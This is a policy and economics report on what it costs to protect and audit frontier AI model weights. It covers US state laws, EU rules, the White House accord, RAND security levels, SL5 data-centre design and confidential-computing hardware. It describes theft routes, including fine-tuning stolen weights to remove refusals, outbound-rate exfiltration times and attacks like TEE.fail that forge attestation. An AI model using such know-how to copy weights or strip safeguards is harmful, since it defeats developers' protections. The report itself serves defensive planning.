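# What it costs to secure and independently audit frontier AI model weights

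## What the rules require and which costs count

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, store each finished model's weights in a set of very large files. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Governments in the United States and Europe now have rules that affect how developers protect these files, and some of the rules involve outside auditors. Compliance takes money and time. How much depends on what each rule requires and on which spending is counted as compliance rather than as the firm's own protection against theft.

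### Why weights matter to a thief

Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from RAND (2024), a report by an American research organisation whose staff interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It focuses on weights rather than training data or source code because the weights embody the whole expense of training. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who builds an equal model honestly has to pay for the computing, gather the data and work out the methods. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words)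 by the estimate RAND used.

A stolen copy also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Firms that sell access to a model normally keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can filter and log those requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but it can do none of this when a thief runs the model elsewhere. The stolen copy will still refuse dangerous requests at first, because that training is stored in the weights, but the thief can train it further until it stops refusing. No one can recall a leaked file. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently. The cases it cites involved Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

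Some features of weights make them easier to protect. They take up terabytes, so a large transfer is easier to notice than the theft of an architecture, which an engineer can memorize. Most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, so a firm can provide interfaces that let them use the model and make the weights harder to copy. However, paying customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which rules out the simplest protection, keeping the weights on a machine with no outside connection.

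RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker that a system at each level can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
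| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The dollar figures are attackers' budgets, not the price of defence, which may be far higher or lower. The attacker's budget grows tenfold between SL3 and SL4 and a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5. The scale rests on expert judgement, and nobody has tested an SL5 data centre with a billion-dollar attack. RAND's researchers collected estimates of which attackers could carry out which kinds of attack, sent the tentative scores back for comment, held workshops and took a rounded average. They report that the experts sometimes disagreed strongly.

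### The duties now in force or dated

Three American states have frontier AI laws: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. All three follow the same core regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and their thresholds match. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a firm that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue threshold matters a good deal for cost because all frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents, but only large ones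 must have a safety framework and, in Illinois, an audit.

The table compares the state laws with the White House accord and the European rules. Its entries for the states follow the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule and date | Who it covers | Outside check | Legal force | Level of weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
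| California SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | None | Binding; penalties up to $1 million | None set; the firm describes its own practices |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same | None | Binding; up to $1 million, then $3 million | None set; the firm describes its own practices |
| Illinois Act, from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Same | Independent audit every year | Binding; up to $1 million, then $3 million | None set; audit includes the firm's own framework |
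| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Six signatories, no threshold | External auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary | None set; firms adopt minimum internal standards |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, since August 2025 | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue floor | External model evaluation, with exceptions; security reviews | Act binding, Code voluntary | The firm names the attackers, with a minimum list |

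#### California and New York

Both states require a large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is a document on how the firm assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists ten subjects for the framework, the seventh of which is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Unreleased" most naturally means that the firm has not put the weights up for download, since there is little point in guarding weights that anyone can download.

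The developer must describe in detail how it secures its model weights, and then do what it described. The law doesn't specify how strong those practices must be, so a firm could comply whether its defences would stop only a criminal gang or also a foreign intelligence service. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but theft of the weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. An office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may write rules to implement it, including further reporting requirements.

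An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns. Under the approach that remains, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have powers to verify the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sums up this approach in its title and concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

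#### Illinois

Illinois adopted the framework and added an audit requirement. According to DLA Piper (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI. The Senate voted for the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, every large developer must retain a third party each year to audit its compliance with Section 10, which contains the framework duty. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have the power to do the job. The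 Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, but the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Section 10 obliges a developer to comply with its own framework, so the framework becomes the main yardstick for weight security. A developer that promises defences against criminal syndicates (SL3 in RAND's terms) and has them complies on this point, though a determined state agency could still take the model. A developer that promises SL4 but reaches only SL3 has to explain a material deviation in public and may owe a penalty for breaking its own framework. Both have the same level of security, but only the second faces these consequences, so a cautious legal department will promise less.

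However, the framework must also describe how the firm incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practice, so if a standard for weight security became generally accepted, a firm that ignored it would have to explain why. The firm must only describe its approach, though, and doesn't have to meet the standard. The penalties are modest too. For the smallest firm in scope, with revenue just over $500 million, the $1 million maximum for a first violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, which is too little to persuade a firm to build a new data centre.

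Several terms of the audit will affect its price:

- The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the firm has published.
- The firm may insist that the work take place on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
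- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

On-site review under guard protects secrets, but it probably makes the audit longer and takes up the firm's staff time. It is unclear how thorough the audit must be, because the Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any. A proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, might fill this gap. The Act also does not create a state scheme for approving auditors, which is the subject of a separate California bill, SB 813.

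#### The European Union

Cooley (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules under which developers assess and disclose their risks. It treats independent verification as the new element in Illinois. The grouping fits the Act better than it fits the accompanying Code of Practice.

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for these models and their physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but the statutory duty applies whether or not a company signs.

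Each signatory to the Code sets a Security Goal, which states the attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal has to include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the firm should expect given what its models can do. That minimum is close to RAND's SL3, although the Code defines it by type of attacker and gives no SL number. An appendix lists protective measures, including encryption and an internal register of the devices and places that hold the weights. A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The commitment lapses for a model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, so the cost of protecting an older model can end once open models overtake it.

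The Code calls for independent external evaluators to test models for systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the firm has searched and found no qualified evaluator. It also lists independent reviews among the ways a signatory can gain assurance that its security protections work. Neither provision requires a yearly audit of the firm's whole framework, as Illinois will. On weight security, the Code goes further than any of the state laws because it sets a minimum level of security for firms to aim for.

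#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Elon Musk signed for SpaceX on behalf of xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

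The companies had no deadlines at first. They agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement. Each company must form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will implement the controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

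The controls cover a model's capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, its alignment, and whether it gets into computer systems it should not enter. The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, do not include protecting the weights from theft. A company could therefore have an auditor in place by New Year, as promised, who never checks who can copy the files. The accord still matters for cost because it could lead six large firms to pay for outside auditors a year before Illinois requires anyone to.

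American rules, both binding and voluntary, let developers decide how securely to protect model weights, while the European Code sets a minimum of roughly SL3. For now, the cost of reaching SL4 or SL5 would therefore come from either a developer's voluntary commitment or a future law. Illinois law already requires an audit and sets a date for it.

### Five kinds of cost

Spending on weight security and audits falls under five heads.

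Construction and equipment covers what a firm buys once and keeps: buildings, secured rooms, and chips and other hardware with protective features. Adding protection to a building or system that has already been designed or built, called a retrofit, can cost a very different amount from including the same protection in a new design.

Running costs recur for as long as the protection operates. They include electricity, maintenance, software licences and the computing capacity that the protection uses. For example, confidential computing uses hardware features to keep data and code encrypted or isolated while a chip processes them. If these features slow the chip, the firm needs more chip-hours to serve the same customers.

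Staff time is the pay of everyone who does security or compliance work. This includes security engineers and guards, as well as people who do such work only occasionally, such as a lawyer who redacts the audit report or a researcher who explains a test to the auditor. Illinois's requirement for a detailed assessment of internal controls will add to this cost before the audit begins, because someone has to document the controls first. Latham & Watkins advises firms to prepare by, among other things, formally designating a senior safety officer and writing down how staff escalate an incident.

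Audit fees are what the firm pays an outside assessor, meaning any outside body that audits, tests or certifies it. They also include the charges that states levy to cover their own administration. Illinois and New York will both divide the cost of running their laws pro rata among the large developers. Few firms are in scope, so each share could be noticeable, though an office that mainly receives documents should not cost much by this industry's standards.

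Delay and lost research output is the value of work that happens later or not at all, such as an experiment that waits for access approval or a release that waits for an assessor. Because no one sends an invoice for it, it is the easiest cost to leave out or exaggerate. Its size depends on what the firm restricts access to. RAND notes that many more people need to know the details of an architecture than need to read the full weights, which suggests that a rule covering only weights should slow research less than one that also covers the architecture or the code.

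Cost categories can overlap. When a researcher spends a day with an auditor, the firm loses a day's pay and the experiment the researcher would have run. Adding the experiment's full value to the pay counts the day twice, because the firm would have spent that pay to get the experiment. One-off and yearly costs also can't be added directly. The cost of a building has to be spread over its years of use before it can be compared with an annual audit fee.

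### Incremental cost

The cost of a rule is smaller than the cost of everything the rule mentions. Incremental cost is the spending that the rule causes beyond what the firm would have spent without it:

incremental cost = spending with the rule − spending without the rule

Suppose a rule requires security measures that cost a developer $80 million, but the developer would have spent $40 million of that anyway to protect its trade secrets from competitors. The rule's incremental cost is the other $40 million. If the developer had already planned to spend that remainder two years later, the incremental cost is only the cost of spending it early.

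Firms would almost certainly buy some protection without a rule, since RAND observes that they have always had a commercial motive to secure their models. RAND also judged in 2024 that sufficient security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be", so a demanding standard would add substantial costs. Calculating those added costs requires subtracting what a firm would have spent without the rule, which nobody can observe. The firm has the best idea of that amount, but its account may shift with the audience. It has reason to understate the amount when arguing against a rule and to overstate it when assuring customers that their data were always safe.

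When several laws require the same thing, the added cost of each depends on the order in which they are counted. Charging the full cost of a framework to each of the California, New York and Illinois laws would count the same document three times. Latham & Watkins expects that developers already complying with California's and New York's laws will need no significant new spending for Illinois for more than a year, because the framework and reporting duties are so similar. On that view, nearly all of the added cost of the Illinois law comes from the audit fee, the related staff time and any delay the audit causes. That cost could shrink for the six signatories of the White House accord if the auditors they hire this winter meet the Illinois tests of competence and independence.

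## Engineering estimates for secure data centres

A data centre that could keep model weights from a foreign intelligence service would need different walls, cables and suppliers from an ordinary one. Engineers have now documented much of what it would need, but less information about prices is public. The available figures come from a policy proposal, a cloud company's investment plan and the market for rooms that hold classified material, and each covers different costs.

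### What changes between SL3 and SL5

At SL3 on RAND's scale, a developer has to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. A well-run commercial data centre already has guards, locked doors and cameras, so the extra work at that level probably has more to do with who can read the weights than with the building. Stopping intelligence services requires changes to the site itself, because they can use methods that criminals rarely do, such as picking up signals leaking from equipment, tampering with a server before delivery or recruiting the person who repairs it.

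The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, sets out those changes in detail in its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, came out in March 2026. It adds SL5 requirements to 43 controls, in 10 families, from the security control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

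Eleven of the 43 measures concern systems and communications, nine the supply chain and three the physical site. These counts understate the construction work, because the building rules have no equivalent in NIST's catalogue and are in a separate chapter. The standard describes only the top security level, so it doesn't show which measures SL4 would already need.

#### Entry and shielding

The SL5 standard's building rules draw on Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where American agencies and contractors handle sensitive intelligence. Every machine with a network path to protected material must be in a "Red Zone" that meets an applicable part of the SCIF rules. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them, and pipes, ducts and cables must pass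 through without breaking the seal. Each entrance must have a mantrap, a small lobby with two interlocking doors that stops one person from slipping in behind another. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its material, so a remote site might need its own response force.

Two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. This is a heavier burden for an AI data centre than for an archive because someone has to go in and replace failed hardware. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) observe in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that hardware in these centres fails daily and sometimes hourly.

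Running electronics also give off faint radio signals and leave traces on power lines, and a nearby attacker can sometimes use these to work out what the equipment is processing. The countermeasures are called TEMPEST. The standard calls for radio shielding around the Red Zone, separate power conditioning and a ban on wireless devices. Racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

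#### Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. The machines that handle the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves" within the network. These enclaves run only code the firm has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot open an interactive coding session in an enclave, though they can experiment more freely in the rest of the network. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's device doesn't expose the traffic.

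Hardware at the edge of each enclave also caps how much data can leave per second. The cap works even against an intruder whom nobody has noticed:

minimum time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ outbound rate

If the cap is 1 megabit per second, copying out the weights of a 2-terabyte model would take about 185 days. At 10 megabits per second, it would take 18 or 19. The cap also slows legitimate traffic. If a token takes about four bytes, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second across all users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by, for example, stripping out the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

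The estimates are for a developer whose models carry out AI research in-house. The SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so a firm could not sell online access to a protected model from inside it as firms do today.

The cap could also restrict training. Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly, and any transfer above the cap must go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under this rule. Microsoft already links data centres with dedicated fibre for that purpose, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Losing such links could cost a developer that depends on them more than the shielding would.

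#### Suppliers and lead times

The supply-chain controls include an inventory of suppliers, security terms that bind subcontractors, checks for counterfeits and physical inspection of critical parts, possibly by X-ray. Buyers may struggle to impose these terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), which compares existing standards with the needs of AI training sites, notes that few vendors make the key hardware, which weakens buyers' bargaining position.

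Thiergart and colleagues limited version 0.1 to work that a firm must plan years ahead, but lead times within it still vary a good deal. A firm could probably rewrite its staff access agreements in weeks. Shielded buildings take far longer because the requirements affect the choice of site and layout. Building a vetted workforce also takes far longer, and chipmakers have to add protective features before they finalise a design. The firm therefore has to commit money to buildings and chips before it knows whether it will ever need SL5.

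The amount of building work also depends on what the firm wants to protect. A firm that guards only its weights and cryptographic keys falls under a different part of the SCIF rules from one that also fears sabotage or theft of its research methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, find that protecting the research methods alone against highly capable states could require isolated facilities and compartmentalised supply chains, and that some measures could take years to prepare.

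### What the public figures cover

The broadest figure comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's proposal for a national programme. Nevo, who also worked on the report that introduced the SL scale, writes that building full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding", but the essay shows no calculation. The figure is for several government-owned facilities, to be built after a feasibility study and small pilot sites. The essay gives only their total cost, without separating out the security premium, which is the extra cost over an ordinary data centre of the same size.

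Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for American government customers, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the computing capacity alone could cost tens of billions of dollars, so it doesn't follow from Nevo's figure that security multiplies the cost of a data centre.

Amazon's figure is also a whole-facility price, covering regions for Top Secret and Secret work and a less restricted government cloud. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) lists data handling, isolation from commercial projects and the nationality of employees among the standards that set such sites apart. Those requirements overlap with SL5 but fall well short of it. Other companies are entering the same market. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports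 that, as of July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos planned to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres.

#### Prices of classified rooms

Since the SL5 standard borrows from SCIF rules, SCIF prices are the closest available comparison. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) estimates that larger rooms cost around $500 per square foot and that smaller or more complex ones often cost more than $1,000. The builders must be American citizens, some with security clearances, which narrows the choice of contractors. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a similar range of $350 to $1,000.

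Simply comparing these prices with ordinary building costs doesn't give the security premium. RSMeans' *Data Center Construction Costs 2026* reports a national average for new commercial buildings of $490 to $500 per square foot in the first three quarters of 2025. Subtracting that from Plante Moran's figure for a large SCIF would leave no premium, most likely because many SCIF prices cover fitting out a room in an existing building, while the commercial average covers the entire structure. The standard unit costs in the American military's facilities pricing guide, DoD (2026), don't give the premium either, because they leave out cybersecurity, the installation of intrusion detection and stronger antiterrorism measures.

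An older model from the US Army Corps of Engineers does isolate the premium. USACE's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) takes the price of a general office building and calculates what a SCIF adds to it:

added cost per square foot = office cost per square foot × sum of the factors

The middle column of the table follows the Corps's example of a 7,500-square-foot SCIF. The right-hand column applies the same factors to a site closer to an SL5 data centre.

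| Factor | Medium room, low or medium threat, no shielding | Over 50,000 square feet, high threat, shielded |
|---|---|---|
| Construction: size | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Construction: shielding and soundproofing | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Construction: American labour | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Security labour: size | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Security labour: threat level | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Security labour: shielding | 0.10 | 0.20 |
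| Total | 1.70 | 2.70 |

In the Corps's example, the SCIF occupies 17 per cent of a headquarters building and adds $3.2 million to a base cost of $7.0 million. More than half of the addition pays for security during construction, including people who watch the builders, which an estimate based only on building materials would omit.

A rough calculation applies these factors to a 100-megawatt data centre, assuming a secured area of 200,000 square feet and ordinary construction costs of $500 per square foot. The shielded, high-threat version adds about $270 million. Without shielding, at the lower threat level, the factors total 1.50 and add $150 million. If the whole centre costs about $3.85 billion, the same per megawatt as Amazon's plan, the premium is between 4 and 7 per cent. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study of data-centre economics (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy,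 2026), points to why the premium is small: computing equipment makes up the large majority of capital spending.

The estimate is probably low. The Corps's guidance expired in 2014, before the current shielding rules, and was meant for early budgeting of office space. A data hall has far more power and cooling lines running through its walls than an office. The estimate also leaves out the cost of shielded racks, encryption devices, protected chips and guarding the site once it opens.

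### Building security in or adding it later

Shielding is difficult to add to a finished building because it only works as a continuous enclosure. A builder can wrap an empty shell in conductive material and plan each opening, but in a working data hall the same job means stripping walls and ceilings behind live equipment and rerouting power and cooling. The operator would probably have to move the servers out or switch them off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt centre with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a retrofit can cost months of lost revenue as well as the building work.

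Owners of classified rooms (SCIFs) have faced a similar problem since the American government tightened the SCIF rules in March 2025. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that lawyers at Holland & Knight described the changes as the largest in 15 years. Because the shielding has to be part of the walls, ceilings and doors, Holland & Knight (2025) expect that many existing SCIFs, and perhaps most, will need a complete rebuild. Owners usually get four to five years to comply, according to Area Development. An early SL5 site could likewise meet every current rule and soon need rebuilding, because its standard is still at version 0.1.

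*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an IAPS think-tank report that drew on 21 security experts, concludes that including security features from the outset is simpler and more cost-effective than retrofitting them, and sometimes the only option. In its draft, NIST also expects early design to lower the cost of later fixes, but gives no ratio. The claim that early design saves money is well supported, but these sources don't establish how much it saves.

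A firm could also build in stages, paying now for the parts that are hardest to change, such as the shell, layout and cable routes, and leaving the rest until it needs SL5. The Task Force's six-month target depends on this kind of preparation. If the firm never moves to SL5, it will have wasted the early spending, but that would be much less than the cost of a full SL5 site.

### What RAND's buildable design gives up

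The SL5 standard is meant to protect a developer's whole working environment, including training and research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, has a narrower scope and proposes SL5 sites that only run finished models, which is called inference. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and controls movement between them with data diodes, devices that physically let data flow in only one direction. It uses mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND concludes that builders could start today with proven technologies, though it recommends detailed design and prototypes first.

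This design makes the centre less flexible, since it has limited connections to the outside, its software is fixed and few people may enter. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation by a RAND researcher and a safety engineer, Comer and Young (2026) derive such a design by listing the steps a data centre must perform, removing every step and feature it can do without, and then defining limits on what remains. Their version has no networking and minimal staff on site, and users have to tolerate delays and intermittent service. They see limited benefit in the usual approach of adding controls to a general-purpose system.

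A simpler system has fewer parts to secure, which should hold down engineering costs. However, fixed software would make it harder to adopt a new model or a faster way of running one, and limited connections would rule out most commercial customers. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where users may accept those limits.

It also leaves training unprotected, so a thief could copy the weights at the training site before they reached the secure centre. Nevo's proposed pilot sites would have the same gap, since they would run models but not train them from scratch. Nevo suggests using them in emergencies to house models that turn out, after training, to need strong protection.

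### Controls that nobody can price yet

Much of what a secure AI data centre needs has not been specified precisely enough for a contractor to price, since a contractor can quote for a wall of a stated thickness but not for "adequate" shielding. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that established standards and best practices specifically for AI data-centre security are lacking. NIST's draft SP 800-239, open for comment until 25 September 2026, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort, although these are the parts a construction firm would most need specified. The draft's advice is general even within its scope. For instance, it mentions that some high-security centres can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves, but sets no rate.

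The Foundation for American Innovation compared the needs of AI training sites with widely used security standards and found several gaps:

- **Internal traffic.** Most standards concentrate on data entering and leaving a site. In AI training, huge volumes move between chips inside it, and the chip networks have no points at which to inspect that traffic.
- **Management systems.** Operators use separate controllers to restart servers and update their basic software. An attacker who takes over these controllers could spread across the whole cluster.
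- **Checkpoints.** During training, the system regularly saves its progress so that it can recover from a failure. Each saved file is also a portable copy of the model, and existing standards don't protect it sufficiently.
- **Electromagnetic leakage.** Standards for data centres rarely require enough protection outside classified settings.

Closing the first gap requires equipment that has not yet been developed, so even a perfect rule would not be enough. The other three gaps look closer to ordinary engineering.

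The Foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an existing catalogue, which is how Thiergart and colleagues built the SL5 standard. But the answers to several questions they list as open would change the price considerably.

| Open question in the SL5 standard | Likely effect on cost |
|---|---|
| How much data may leave an enclave per second | Decides how much work has to move inside the enclave |
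| Whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building | Could turn a purchase of cabinets into a separate construction project |
| Whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding or less | Changes the price of every rack that handles protected weights |
| Whether separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire protection | Separate systems would mean buying much of this equipment twice |
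| Whether a firm may accredit its own building | Government accreditation could add waiting time |

The last question also matters for outside audits. Version 0.1 lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager certify the building, but expresses doubt that this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### The price of a late opening

Security work can also cost money by delaying a data centre's opening. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a new 100-megawatt American centre and valued it at roughly $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late reduces that value by $543 million, which is more than 5 per cent and a larger loss than a doubling of electricity prices would cause. A three-month delay reduces it by $178 million, about a third of the one-year loss. This is well below the nearly $600 million in revenue the centre would earn in three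 months, because most of that revenue is delayed rather than lost.

The table compares the delay with a security premium of a few per cent on the cost of the centre.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million | Model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Cost of building and equipping the centre | $3.85 billion | Assumption, in proportion to the plan by Amazon |
| Premium of 3 per cent | $115 million | Assumed rate |
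| Premium of 5 per cent | $190 million | Assumed rate |
| Premium equal to a three-month delay | 4.6 per cent | $178 million ÷ $3.85 billion |

On these figures, a three-month delay costs more than a 3 per cent premium and slightly less than a 5 per cent one. The delay and the 3 per cent premium together cost $293 million. Each month of delay costs about $59 million, so a developer could reasonably pay that much extra for a design that saves a month.

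The comparison rests on several further assumptions:

- The centre matches the modelled one, which is a commercial site with Nvidia GB200 chips, a twelve-year life and funding from the owner's own cash.
- Security work postpones the opening by the full three months.
- A delay for security costs the same as the delays in the model, which come mainly from permits and power connections.
- The owner pays the premium at the start and gets no tax relief on it.
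- Once open, the secure centre earns as much as an ordinary one.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and trust the trends more than any single figure. The second assumption needs particular care because the loss could be lower or higher than $178 million. American projects take about 24 months on average from approval to first operation, and a builder who installs shielding while the site waits for a grid connection may lose no time. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so an ordinary delay leaves little money idle. But if an inspector rejected the shielding after the chips were delivered, billions of dollars' worth of them would sit unused.

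The last assumption is the least realistic for SL5, given the limits on outgoing data and outside connections. A secure centre that earned 10 per cent less than an ordinary one would lose nearly $20 million a month. After about nine months, the total loss would exceed the cost of the three-month delay.

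## Benchmarks of protected hardware

Confidential computing is designed to stop administrators, and intruders who control a server's software, from reading the weights out of its memory, which walls and guards do little to prevent. It uses some of the chips' capacity. Chips are the largest expense in an AI data centre, so losing a few per cent of their capacity can cost as much as the shielding.

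### How a chip guards the weights

Confidential computing runs a model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that its own operating system cannot read. On servers with NVIDIA's AI chips (GPUs), which most published benchmarks use, a protected model starts like this:

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on another system.
2. The server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, starts a confidential virtual machine. It encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the host software never holds.
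3. The GPU starts in confidential mode and produces a report on its identity and configuration, signed with a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory. The main processor adds a signed measurement of the software it has loaded.
4. A verification service compares this evidence with reference values for known good versions. This check is called attestation.
5. If the values match, NVIDIA's design has a key broker release the decryption key into the protected memory.
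6. The weights cross to the GPU over an encrypted link, and a hardware barrier keeps the host out of the GPU's memory.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not delay individual requests. The arithmetic can run at nearly full speed because the weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory behind the barrier.

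Attestation shows which code a machine loaded, not whether that code is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains. If an approved program has a flaw that leaks weights, the machine will still pass attestation. Developers therefore also need to review and sign the code that handles the weights.

### Attacks that remain open

The most serious gap is in protection against physical attacks. In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that, according to SecurityWeek, uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to watch the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so the attacker can work out secret keys from the repetitions. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix requires changing the encryption circuits inside the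 processor. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations.

The stolen secrets include the keys that sign attestation reports. A thief with these keys could forge a report for an unprotected server and might then receive the key to the weights.

Manufacturers generally don't promise to stop such attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, and AMD's design relies on the host not tampering with the machine. *TEE Anchor* expects guarded data centres to resist these attacks better because the attacker has to install a device. A developer that buys protected chips therefore still has to pay for guards and secured rooms.

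Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation on EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor.

### Results on a single chip

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that in confidential mode, a B300 GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation did matrix arithmetic at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. Performance losses in confidential mode come from communication between the main processor and the GPU.

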